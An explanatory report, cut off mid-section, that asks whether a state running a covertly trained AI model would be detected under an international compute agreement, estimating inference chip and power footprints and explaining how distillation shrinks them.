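# Distillation, efficient inference and the footprint of a covertly trained AI model

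## Why using a covert model was expected to reveal it

Researchers and some government advisers have begun to work out how states could agree to limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, much as arms control treaties limit missiles and warheads. *AI 2040*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a narrower agreement in which the two states would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and an undeclared run above that amount would be a breach.

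Suppose a state signs such an agreement but trains a forbidden model anyway, and the other parties miss the training of this covert model. They still have a second chance to detect it, because an unused model gives its owner no advantage. To gain a military, economic, scientific or intelligence advantage from the model (strategic exploitation), the state has to run it, which takes computer chips and electricity. If a worthwhile advantage takes very many chips, the state will have to build data centres to house them, and outsiders may notice the construction.

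An agreement can survive an occasional failure to detect a training run if using the resulting model would reveal it. Otherwise, verifiers may have no fair chance of catching the violation once training ends.

### Training and inference

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides the life of a model into three phases. In training, chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour in more detail. The third phase is inference, the use of the finished model, in which a language model reads a request and writes its answer one token (roughly three-quarters of an English word) at a time.

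When Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025, training the largest models took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips running in close synchrony for months, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer pays that cost once per model. The hardware needed for inference depends on how much the model is used. One copy answering one analyst's questions needs little, while a million copies working day and night need a great deal, and the costs continue for as long as the model is in use.

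Since developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, some of the gain in capability has come from spending more computation on each answer. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. The extra computation partly helps verifiers detect a covert model, because a model that writes ten thousand tokens to reach an answer keeps more chips busy than one that writes two hundred.

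### What verifiers can observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state that tries to show its compliance, and the Verifier is the government or international body that checks it. The Prover declares its large computing clusters and what it does with them, and the Verifier has to test whether the declarations are true and complete. They could be incomplete because the Prover puts a known data centre to an undeclared use, or because it owns chips the Verifier doesn't know about. Using a covert model would involve one or the other. Harack and colleagues stress that absence is hard to prove. No single demonstration can show that a state lacks a capability, although a state can show that it has one by demonstrating it.

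Chips are the best place to start. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI consumes and find that high-end chips have few other uses and, in quantity, take up a lot of space. Data and algorithms take up almost none. The supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their fabrication, so records could begin at a handful of factories. Verifiers could then subtract the chips accounted for in declared uses from the total that exist, which would give an upper limit on the state's hidden stock, the chips that the other parties do not know of. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would invalidate this limit.

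Electricity use is weaker evidence because everything else uses electricity too, although large AI data centres draw unusually high power for their size and often have their own substations. The buildings are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one independent check within a wider toolkit. Baker and colleagues rank it lower, among the supplementary methods that a determined state could evade. Images also show the rough scale of a data centre but very little about the computing inside it.

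Anyone involved in a covert model may also talk about it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret data centre would add builders, suppliers, guards and accountants. But these figures are for creating a model. Running one on a small scale takes few people, so Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably catch it.

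A Verifier might also notice the results of using the model, such as a sudden run of scientific discoveries or an unexplained military advance. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility but put little weight on it, so the expectation rests mainly on physical evidence. The effects might appear only after the model had done damage or given an unfair advantage, and nobody could quickly tell whether they came from a forbidden model, a permitted one or ordinary human work. A state that used the model inside a single organisation, for instance to speed up its own AI research, could delay the visible effects further.

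### The four premises

Spelled out, the expectation has four parts, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Volume: the advantage that a state draws from a covert model grows with how much it uses the model, so that a little use yields only a little.
2. Hardware: a large volume of use requires many chips and much power.
3. Visibility: at the scale that matters, the other parties can detect the chips, the power, the buildings or the people.
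4. No reserve: the state does not already have enough hidden capacity to do the work without building more.

An inequality shows how they fit together. Let V be the volume of use that brings a worthwhile advantage, c the number of chips per unit of volume, H the hidden stock, and D the smallest addition of new capacity that verifiers would notice. Use gives the state away only if

V × c − H > D.

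Detection is probabilistic in practice, so D is not a sharp threshold. Still, the expectation holds only if V and c are large and H and D are small.

The no-reserve premise is weaker than it looks, because the state needed chips to train its covert model. If it used a hidden cluster, those chips are free to run the model once training ends, so H starts at about the size of the training cluster. If it misused declared chips instead, its ability to run the model on them depends on whether it can keep misusing them. Only a more limited version of the premise holds, which is that the state may well have hidden chips, but too few to exploit the model on the scale it wants.

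Distillation and more efficient inference lower c. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs or internal probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The student then needs less memory and less computation for each token. Better software also lowers c, as does quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. If these methods together cut c to a tenth, V × c also falls to a tenth, while H and D stay the same. A deployment that would have needed five times the hidden stock now needs only half of it, so the state doesn't have to build anything. A state with no hidden stock would still have to build, but perhaps on a scale below D. An attack on the hardware premise therefore also weakens the premises about visibility and the reserve, even though the satellites are as good as before and the state has no more chips.

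V may not be constant, though, because advantage is relative. If rivals run their permitted models just as efficiently, the covert model may have to do more work to put its owner ahead.

Efficiency aside, the volume premise is also weak because some uses may need very little output. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. Such a weapon would be dangerous, but it may give a state little strategic advantage if the state dare not use it. Even so, small-scale use can't be assumed to be harmless.

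### Where the assumption appears in print

None of these authors sets out all four premises. The most direct statement comes from Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute: "Operational AI systems require continuous inference at scale." This amounts to the hardware premise at most. The article is about military competition between the United States and China and does not discuss treaties or detection. Dotterrer uses the sentence to support the point that armed forces need computing capacity long after training ends. He also writes that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve months, and that military AI must increasingly run on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases, cut off from any data centre. Both remarks are in tension with the idea that military use must always be visible as a large installation.

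Baker and colleagues come closer to the subject, and here the assumption lies in the scope. They cover "large-scale" computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, and they say that verifiers can oversee computing of this size to set rules on frontier development and "associated mass deployment". They chose this threshold because checking smaller amounts would mean intruding on ordinary consumer equipment (100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips) and because small violations tend to disappear into measurement error. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, and they suggest that only two of their six layers of verification might cope with small deployments: security features inside the chips and taps on the network between them. Both depend on the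 chips in question having such features or taps.

Harack and colleagues make the strongest statement about visibility, writing that the most powerful and disruptive forms of AI currently use enormous amounts of computation and so need "highly visible infrastructure". Their evidence is the cost of training. Someone can write a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas an AI system of even middling significance cost at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This is a good argument about making models, but it does not apply to using them. They acknowledge in a note that once a large open-source model exists, people can modify it and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars, with a drastically smaller footprint that is much harder to govern.

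The rest of the report by Harack and colleagues also casts some doubt on the assumption. They judge deployment generally harder to regulate than development. They design their proposals to work even if algorithms improve fast, and they think assuming that developers will use distillation is more practical than trying to detect it, because proving where training data came from could require tracking the output of every large model. One of their questions for future work is whether use could be policed through a provably limited supply of deployment hardware or electric power, which is close to the idea tested here.

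Other work hardly discusses the use of a covert model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers ten methods for detecting two kinds of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Running an existing model is not a separate violation in that scheme and would be detected only if it needed an unauthorised data centre. More recent technical work often deals with clusters the Verifier already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to gather evidence of what declared machines have computed, but preventing undeclared computing is "fully outside" its scope.

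### Why efficiency is a different problem from a hidden cluster

Daley gives a reason to treat more efficient inference separately from evasion. He describes a clandestine cluster as a detection problem, because verifiers have to find it. A training run spread over several firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution, because verifiers may see every part and still fail to add the parts up or identify who is responsible. Algorithmic efficiency is "different again" because it changes how much capability a given amount of computation produces, so a run that respects the agreed limit can still produce the result the limit was meant to prevent.

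Daley's argument is about training, but it also applies to use. Verifiers can respond to a hidden cluster with better chip records or more inspections, both of which lower D. Efficiency gains, however, let the cluster's owner do more with it without changing how visible it is. A cluster that negotiators exempted as too small to matter may become large enough without any change an inspector could see. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe the same difficulty for training in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025): an ideal regime might exempt data centres that cannot support large training runs, but algorithmic progress keeps making smaller amounts of computing more capable.

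The obvious remedy, lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, brings more sites under inspection, including many with nothing to hide. Daley argues that each increase in access also exposes more of what a state legitimately wants to keep secret. Regularly lowering the threshold therefore means renegotiating it regularly, on worse terms each time. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given level of capability out of reach indefinitely while chips grow more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier and gain time for defences, and limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more.

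The fallback is weaker still because it catches a covert model only once the model is in use. Daley remarks that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information rather than a warning. If the state expands its use gradually, each fall in c further delays the point when the deployment outgrows the hidden stock and becomes large enough to notice.

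## How many chips and how much power it takes to run a model

The number of chips per unit of use, c, is the easiest quantity in the inequality to estimate, because it follows from a few properties of the model and the chip. The chips need enough memory to hold the model, which sets the size of the smallest installation that can run it. They also need to produce tokens fast enough for all the work under way, which sets the size of any larger installation.

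The calculations use one example, the reference deployment. Its model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), but uses only 50 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. Engineers call such a model sparse, or a mixture of experts, because it consists largely of separate blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model is undistilled, and would be the teacher if its owner later distilled it. A copy means one continuous stream of work, such as an AI agent doing a single task, and it writes 50 tokens a second (about 2,250 words a minute). Many copies share one set of parameters. The deployment runs either 10,000 or 1,000,000 copies.

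The model's size is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

### The smallest installation

The memory that a deployment needs is

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter + copies × context length × cache bytes per token

The first term is the model itself. The second is the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text processed so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Context length is the length of that text in tokens.

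The reference model takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 chips would just hold it. H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves about 280 GB for the cache and working space. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the cache of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier sparse model, at about 60 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a copy with 5,000 tokens of context needs 0.3 GB, so several hundred copies fit beside the model, and the owner needs the same 16 chips to run one copy or two hundred.

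### Why chips write far below their rated speed

To write one token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the reference model performs about 100 billion. An H100 can perform up to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, it could write 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 copies of the model. Real installations reach about a tenth of that or less, largely because of limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory.

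Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again at every step. For the simplest case, a short context and a model on one chip that uses all its parameters for every token, Erdil gives

time per step = the larger of (parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch ÷ operations per second)

The batch is the number of copies for which the chip computes a token in the same step. The chip fetches the weights once per step for the whole batch, so fetching time doesn't depend on the batch size, but arithmetic time grows with each copy. At the H100's bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes a second, the two times are equal at a batch of about 300. Below that, an extra copy adds almost no time to the step. With a single copy, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

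Sparse models need much larger batches. If each token uses a twentieth of the experts, the average expert processes only a twentieth of the batch, so it takes about 6,000 copies to give each expert the 300 tokens it needs. The chips still have to fetch nearly all the experts' weights. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 20 tokens uses 64% of the experts, and a batch of 100 uses more than 99%.

The 16-chip minimum is slightly too small for the reference speed. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated memory bandwidth. At that rate, 16 H100s take 25 milliseconds to read a trillion one-byte parameters, so with a full batch each copy can generate at most 40 tokens a second. The owner can exceed this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, or by spreading one set of parameters over more chips. With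 128 chips, reading the parameters takes about 3 milliseconds.

Adding servers to a single group also raises the output of each server, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s in which engineers spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 across many servers. Each eight-chip server generated 22,300 tokens a second, about five times as many as under a conventional arrangement on the same hardware. The engineers attribute the gain largely to batches four times as large, which were possible because each chip had to hold less of the model. A deployment of a few dozen chips is therefore less efficient per copy than one of several hundred. Beyond that, the footprint grows roughly in proportion to use.

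### The reference deployment in chips and megawatts

For anything well above the minimum, the number of chips is

chips = copies × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (operations per second × achieved fraction)

The achieved fraction is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into this arithmetic, and it has to be measured. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so the fraction in the LMSYS test works out to about 10%. DeepSeek's own servers reached about 7% while generating text, but users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second. Generating text faster means using smaller batches, which lowers the fraction. In Erdil's theoretical model of an efficient H100 installation for DeepSeek-V3, each copy generates 116 tokens a second, and the output per chip corresponds to only 2%. For 50 tokens a second, 5% is a reasonable middle value.

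Each H100 then generates 1,000 tokens a second and runs 20 copies of the reference model, so c, the number of chips per copy, is 1/20. Running 10,000 copies takes 500 chips, and running a million takes 50,000.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. A cautious allowance that includes its share of the server, network and cooling is 1.3 kilowatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats 10 megawatts (MW) as equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, which implies 1 kilowatt each. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the 10,000 copies draw 0.65 MW and the million copies draw 65 MW.

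### Checking the estimate against DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for 24 hours of its public service, starting at noon on 27 February 2025. The figures are old for this field, but they cover the website, the app and the developer API, for both DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. The service ran on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower links between chips. It used 226.75 eight-chip servers on average and 278 at the peak. Over the 24 hours, it processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

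A server wrote about 14,800 tokens a second or read about 73,700, including those already in the cache. At those rates, the day's writing would occupy 131 servers and the reading 96, which adds up to the reported average. A calculation that counts only writing therefore leaves out the roughly two-fifths of the hardware used for reading.

DeepSeek's service generated about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, averaged over all 1,814 chips and including the work of processing input. The reference model has more active parameters, so the same hardware would generate about 790 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, ten thousand copies would need about 630 chips and 0.8 MW, which is close to the estimate. The true requirement for H100s is probably higher, because DeepSeek's users received text at less than half the reference speed.

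A price comparison also suggests that the estimate of 500 chips could be too low by a factor of three for this generation of hardware, though a factor of ten is unlikely. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running R1 on H100s at $0.59 per million tokens, counting both tokens read and tokens written, when each user gets 54 tokens a second. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, each chip handles about 940 tokens a second. If half of those are written tokens, the 10,000 copies would need about 1,400 chips and 1.9 MW. In the same comparison, the cost per token on the newer GB200 chip is about a seventh as high.

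At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, DeepSeek's figures imply that its worldwide service drew between 2 and 3 MW. The 10,000 reference copies would generate 43 billion tokens a day, about a quarter of the daily output of DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025. A million copies would generate 26 times as much as that service.

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast it can generate text. Analysts often add up stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by comparing their rated operations per second. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second against the H800's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. Yet LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second from an H20 server running R1. That is nearly two-fifths of DeepSeek's figure for the H800 and about a quarter of LMSYS's figure for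 the H100. The tests used different software and prompt lengths, so these ratios are approximate. Verifiers who measure a hidden stock by arithmetic speed alone would underestimate how fast such chips can run a finished model.

### Figures from 2026

Newer disclosures cover models close to the reference in size. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, June 2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 chips, running the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt at 50 tokens a second per user. It puts the all-in draw of a B200 at 2.17 kilowatts. The 10,000 copies write 500,000 tokens a second, so they need about 1 MW and 460 chips if the measure counts only written tokens, and more if it also counts tokens read. Newer chips reduce the number of machines by more than they reduce the power, because each chip draws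 more.

The published cost for the later GB300 is $0.156 per million output tokens, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At about $2.31 per chip-hour, the rate used in other published cost figures for the GB300, each chip would have to generate about 4,100 tokens a second. At that speed, about 120 chips would be enough.

Agents with long contexts need far more chips and power. The developers of the open-source serving software vLLM (2026) tested it on recorded sessions of coding agents, in which a typical request contained 142,000 tokens and the answer only 444. Twelve GB300s ran 256 such sessions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at once, and each session received at least 58 tokens a second 90% of the time. At that ratio, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need about 470 chips, which would use 1 MW even at the B200's power draw.

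These sessions were not writing all the time, however. The 12 chips processed about a million tokens a second in total, nearly all of them input already in the cache. If the typical ratio of input to output held throughout, each session wrote only about 12 tokens a second on average. Copies that wrote continuously at the reference speed would need about four times the hardware, or some 1,900 chips and 4 MW. The lower estimate may be closer for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish or reading the results.

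### Tenfold changes in size and context

Under these formulas, a model with ten times the active parameters needs ten times the chips for the same output. A distilled student might have a tenth of the active parameters, in which case it would need a tenth of the chips. The table assumes the same achieved fraction throughout and 1.3 kilowatts per H100.

| Model and context | Smallest installation | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
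|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 5,000 tokens of context | 16 H100s | 500 H100s, 0.65 MW | 50,000 H100s, 65 MW |
| A tenth of the size | 2 H100s | 50 H100s, 0.07 MW | 5,000 H100s, 6.5 MW |
| Ten times the size | 128 H100s | 5,000 H100s, 6.5 MW | 500,000 H100s, 650 MW |
| Reference size, 50,000 tokens of context, older cache design | 16 H100s | 1,000–2,000 H100s, 1.3–2.6 MW | 100,000–200,000 H100s, 130–260 MW |

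The row for the larger model is probably optimistic, because bigger models are also slower. Erdil finds that the serving speed of a non-sparse model falls with the square root of its size, so a tenfold increase in size cuts speed to about a third. The owner might have to accept slower copies or pay more to run smaller batches. Total size can also be a poor guide to how many sessions a chip can run. In the vLLM tests, 16 GB300s ran only 48 sessions of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is a seventh as many sessions per chip as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although Kimi K3 has less than twice the parameters.

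Longer contexts reduce the number of copies a chip can run, because each copy's cache grows with its context. Batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading caches, since every copy has its own text and the chip must fetch each copy's cache separately at every step. At DeepSeek-V3's 60 kilobytes per token, a copy with 50,000 tokens of context has a 3 GB cache. Twenty such copies would just fit on an H100 alongside its share of the parameters, but reading 60 GB takes 24 milliseconds, and a copy that writes 50 tokens a second has only 20 milliseconds per token. Allowing time for the rest of the work, 5 to 10 copies per chip is realistic, which is the basis for the fourth row. Other designs needed more cache per token. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a non-sparse model from 2024, needs 360 kilobytes per token, so a single copy with 100,000 tokens of context fills almost half an H100.

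Developers have since removed most of this penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose main cache takes 890 bytes per token, less than a sixtieth of Erdil's figure for DeepSeek-V3, so a context of 50,000 tokens takes up about 45 megabytes. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation needed to generate each token by only a quarter. For a covert model of this design, the fourth row of the table would look much like the first, and an estimate that relied on long contexts to keep the footprint large would already be out of date.

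### Training the model compared with running it

Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, three times as many as generating one. Training the reference model on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would take about 10^25 operations. If H100s sustain a third of their 16-bit speed, which is typical for training, this takes a little over 8 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 3,400 chips drawing 4.5 MW in total.

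That covers only the main run. DeepSeek then further trains separate specialist models and merges them into one by distillation, and any developer also uses computation on experiments and failed attempts. The real total is larger, perhaps by several times.

According to Srivathsun's course slides, *DeepSeek Open Infra* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, while Meta used more than 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1. ThePrint reports DeepSeek's claim that the chips for training cost less than $6 million. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is just under 3 million chip-hours, or about two months on those 2,048 chips. The public service cost $87,072 a day at the same price, so ten weeks of use cost as much as the training run. On average, the service used slightly fewer chips than training did.

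A cluster can write tokens about as fast as it trained on them. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as writing, but chips do it far more efficiently because they can process a huge number of known tokens together. By the figures used here, an H100 takes about 0.9 milliseconds to train the reference model on one token and 1 millisecond to write one. The 3,400 chips processed 33 trillion training tokens in 100 days, or 3.8 million a second. When running the model, they can write about 3.4 million a second, enough for 68,000 copies.

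The number of copies a training cluster can run depends on the amount of training data and the length of the training run, but not on the model's size. A larger model needs more chips to train, but each chip can run proportionally fewer copies. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the common rule that developers increase data in step with parameters, so a model ten times larger takes ten times the computation to run and a hundred times the computation to train. If training still took 100 days, the larger model's training cluster could run ten times as many copies, about 680,000.

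Under the inequality, whether the state needs more chips depends on how many copies it runs. Suppose it trained the reference model on a hidden cluster, so that H is 3,400 chips. Running ten thousand copies takes 500 chips, so the state doesn't need to build anything. Even if H100s did three times worse than estimated, the copies would take 1,500 chips, less than half of the cluster. Running a million copies takes 50,000 chips, so the state has to find another 46,600 and about 60 MW to power them. The cluster can run up to about 68,000 copies.

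So the expectation depends on V, the volume of use needed, even before accounting for distillation or any other saving. The hardware premise fails for the undistilled model if a state can get what it wants from ten thousand copies running continuously, but it holds for now if the state needs a million.

A state that trained the model on declared chips may have no hidden ones, and would have to find 500 chips to run it. Verifiers can't assume that measures against covert training would stop it from using declared chips for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but very little bandwidth to the outside. They cannot usefully join a large distributed training run, but they can still receive requests and send back text, which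 the proposal deliberately allows so that legitimate services can continue. Four such groups would be enough to run 10,000 copies of the reference model, and an inspector could not tell from the bandwidth limit which model they were running.

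## How a large model is distilled into a smaller one

Running 10,000 copies of a model with 3 billion active parameters would take about 30 chips, compared with 500 for the reference model. The owner of a large model therefore has a strong reason to transfer as much of its ability as possible to a small one, usually through distillation.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced the term "distillation" in 2015, for models that recognised images and speech. The method is now routine. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that major AI companies distil their own most advanced models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Developers also use distillation to combine models. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron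 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teacher models.

### Choosing a student

The owner first decides how large the student should be, because size determines what it costs to run. The example from here on is a student with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Several companies have released models close to this size. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a distilled model of this size, and *LLMs4All* (2025) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion active.

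The student also needs a starting point. If its parameters are random, it must learn language from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before it can learn anything subtle from a teacher. Starting from an existing small model avoids that stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI built a model for Indian languages on NVIDIA's openly available Nemotron 3 Nano. An owner who has the teacher's parameters can also prune the teacher, deleting the parts that contribute least, and use what remains as the student. The experiments in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) used students made this way.

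A borrowed student may split text into different tokens than the teacher does. The owner then can't compare the two models' probabilities directly and needs an extra method to match them.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a) ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all tokens b of exp(z(b) ÷ τ)

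Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more even. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens a of p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor τ² offsets the weaker corrections that a high temperature would otherwise produce. Ordinary training uses the same formula without a teacher, treating the token that comes next in the text as 100% likely and all others as 0%.

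Suppose a text reads "The fever was caused by a" and the vocabulary has only four words. Two student models, A and B, both give the most likely word the right probability, but B confuses a plausible alternative with an absurd one.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| bacterium | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| parasite | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| piano | 1% | 1% | 30% |
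| Loss if "virus" is the only right answer | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Loss against the teacher's probabilities | | 0.93 | 1.92 |

If the only information is that the next word was "virus", the students score equally well and training does not distinguish between them. The teacher's probabilities reveal student B's error and show which word should gain probability and which should lose it. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's figures would become 45%, 32%, 17% and 6%, which gives the less likely words more influence. Hinton and his colleagues emphasized this effect, but Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1.

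Text alone would eventually convey the same information. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, about 300 of the completions would be "bacterium". Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that training on text sampled from the teacher pursues the same objective as training on its full probabilities. Training on the probabilities is less noisy and so needs less data, which matters because most contexts occur only once.

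The teacher's probabilities also take up a lot of storage. Vocabularies now exceed 100,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, a trillion tokens of text would need about 200,000 terabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that stores only the output of the teacher's last internal layer for each token and recalculates the probabilities from it when the student needs them.

### Imitating written answers and reasoning

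A simpler method is to give the teacher a large set of problems, keep its answers, and train the student to predict them token by token. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the data include its long intermediate steps as well as its final answers. The owner can discard wrong answers wherever a program or an answer key can check them.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained an 8-billion-parameter student model on answers to 400,000 problems. The student then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The gains slowed as the data grew, and the company estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million problems.

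Distillation is difficult partly because the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. When the student generates text on its own, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and it has not been trained to continue from them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite an older result from imitation learning research that the accumulated error grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length of the task. Doubling the length of an answer could therefore quadruple the accumulated error, which is a serious problem for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

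### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The score for a token is

score = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

A positive score makes the student more likely to write that token again in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely. If student B from the table writes "piano", the score is log(0.01 ÷ 0.30), which is about −3.4. "Bacterium" scores +3.4 and "virus" scores 0.

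Thinking Machines demonstrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its worst scores to the start of the phrases that led the student astray. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards the student only for the outcome of the whole attempt, so it doesn't show where the reasoning failed.

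On-policy distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a student. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already imitated a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. Thinking Machines got a similar result with its own student, whose score rose from 60% to 70% after practising on about 77,000 problems. The company estimates that further imitation would have taken nine times as much computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about thirty times as much if the teacher still had to write them.

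On-policy distillation needs an imitation phase first, because it adjusts the probabilities of words and techniques the student already uses occasionally and cannot easily introduce new ones. The Qwen team therefore has its students imitate the teacher's answers before it grades the students' own attempts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images.

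Scoring only the token the student wrote also limits what the student learns. A low score for "piano" reduces its probability but doesn't directly indicate that "bacterium" should replace it. DeepSeek found that this shortcut made training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token at each position in the student's text. It used more than ten specialist teachers in this process for DeepSeek-V4. Few organisations would have to develop these methods themselves, since *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several openly available training tools that already support them.

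The teacher's judgement varies in quality. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher completes a solution less accurately the longer the student's part of it is. An early mistake by the student can mislead the teacher too.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour. To make the student better than the teacher at a task whose results a program can check, the owner can add a round of reinforcement learning. This sometimes damages abilities that the reward does not cover. Raj and colleagues used it to improve their model at mathematics, science and following instructions, but the rewards did not require answers in the language of the question. On one set of tasks in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to score well with an automated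 judge, then used distillation to recover 81% of the abilities it had lost.

DeepSeek reverses the order, using reinforcement learning on its specialist models before merging them by distillation. The compute-intensive trial and error therefore happens separately in each field, such as mathematics or coding.

### When a teacher is worth using

An owner could also train a small model directly on ordinary text and never use the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled comparison of the two approaches, with students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. They measured cross-entropy, the average of the single-answer loss in the table over a large body of unseen text. Their law has the form

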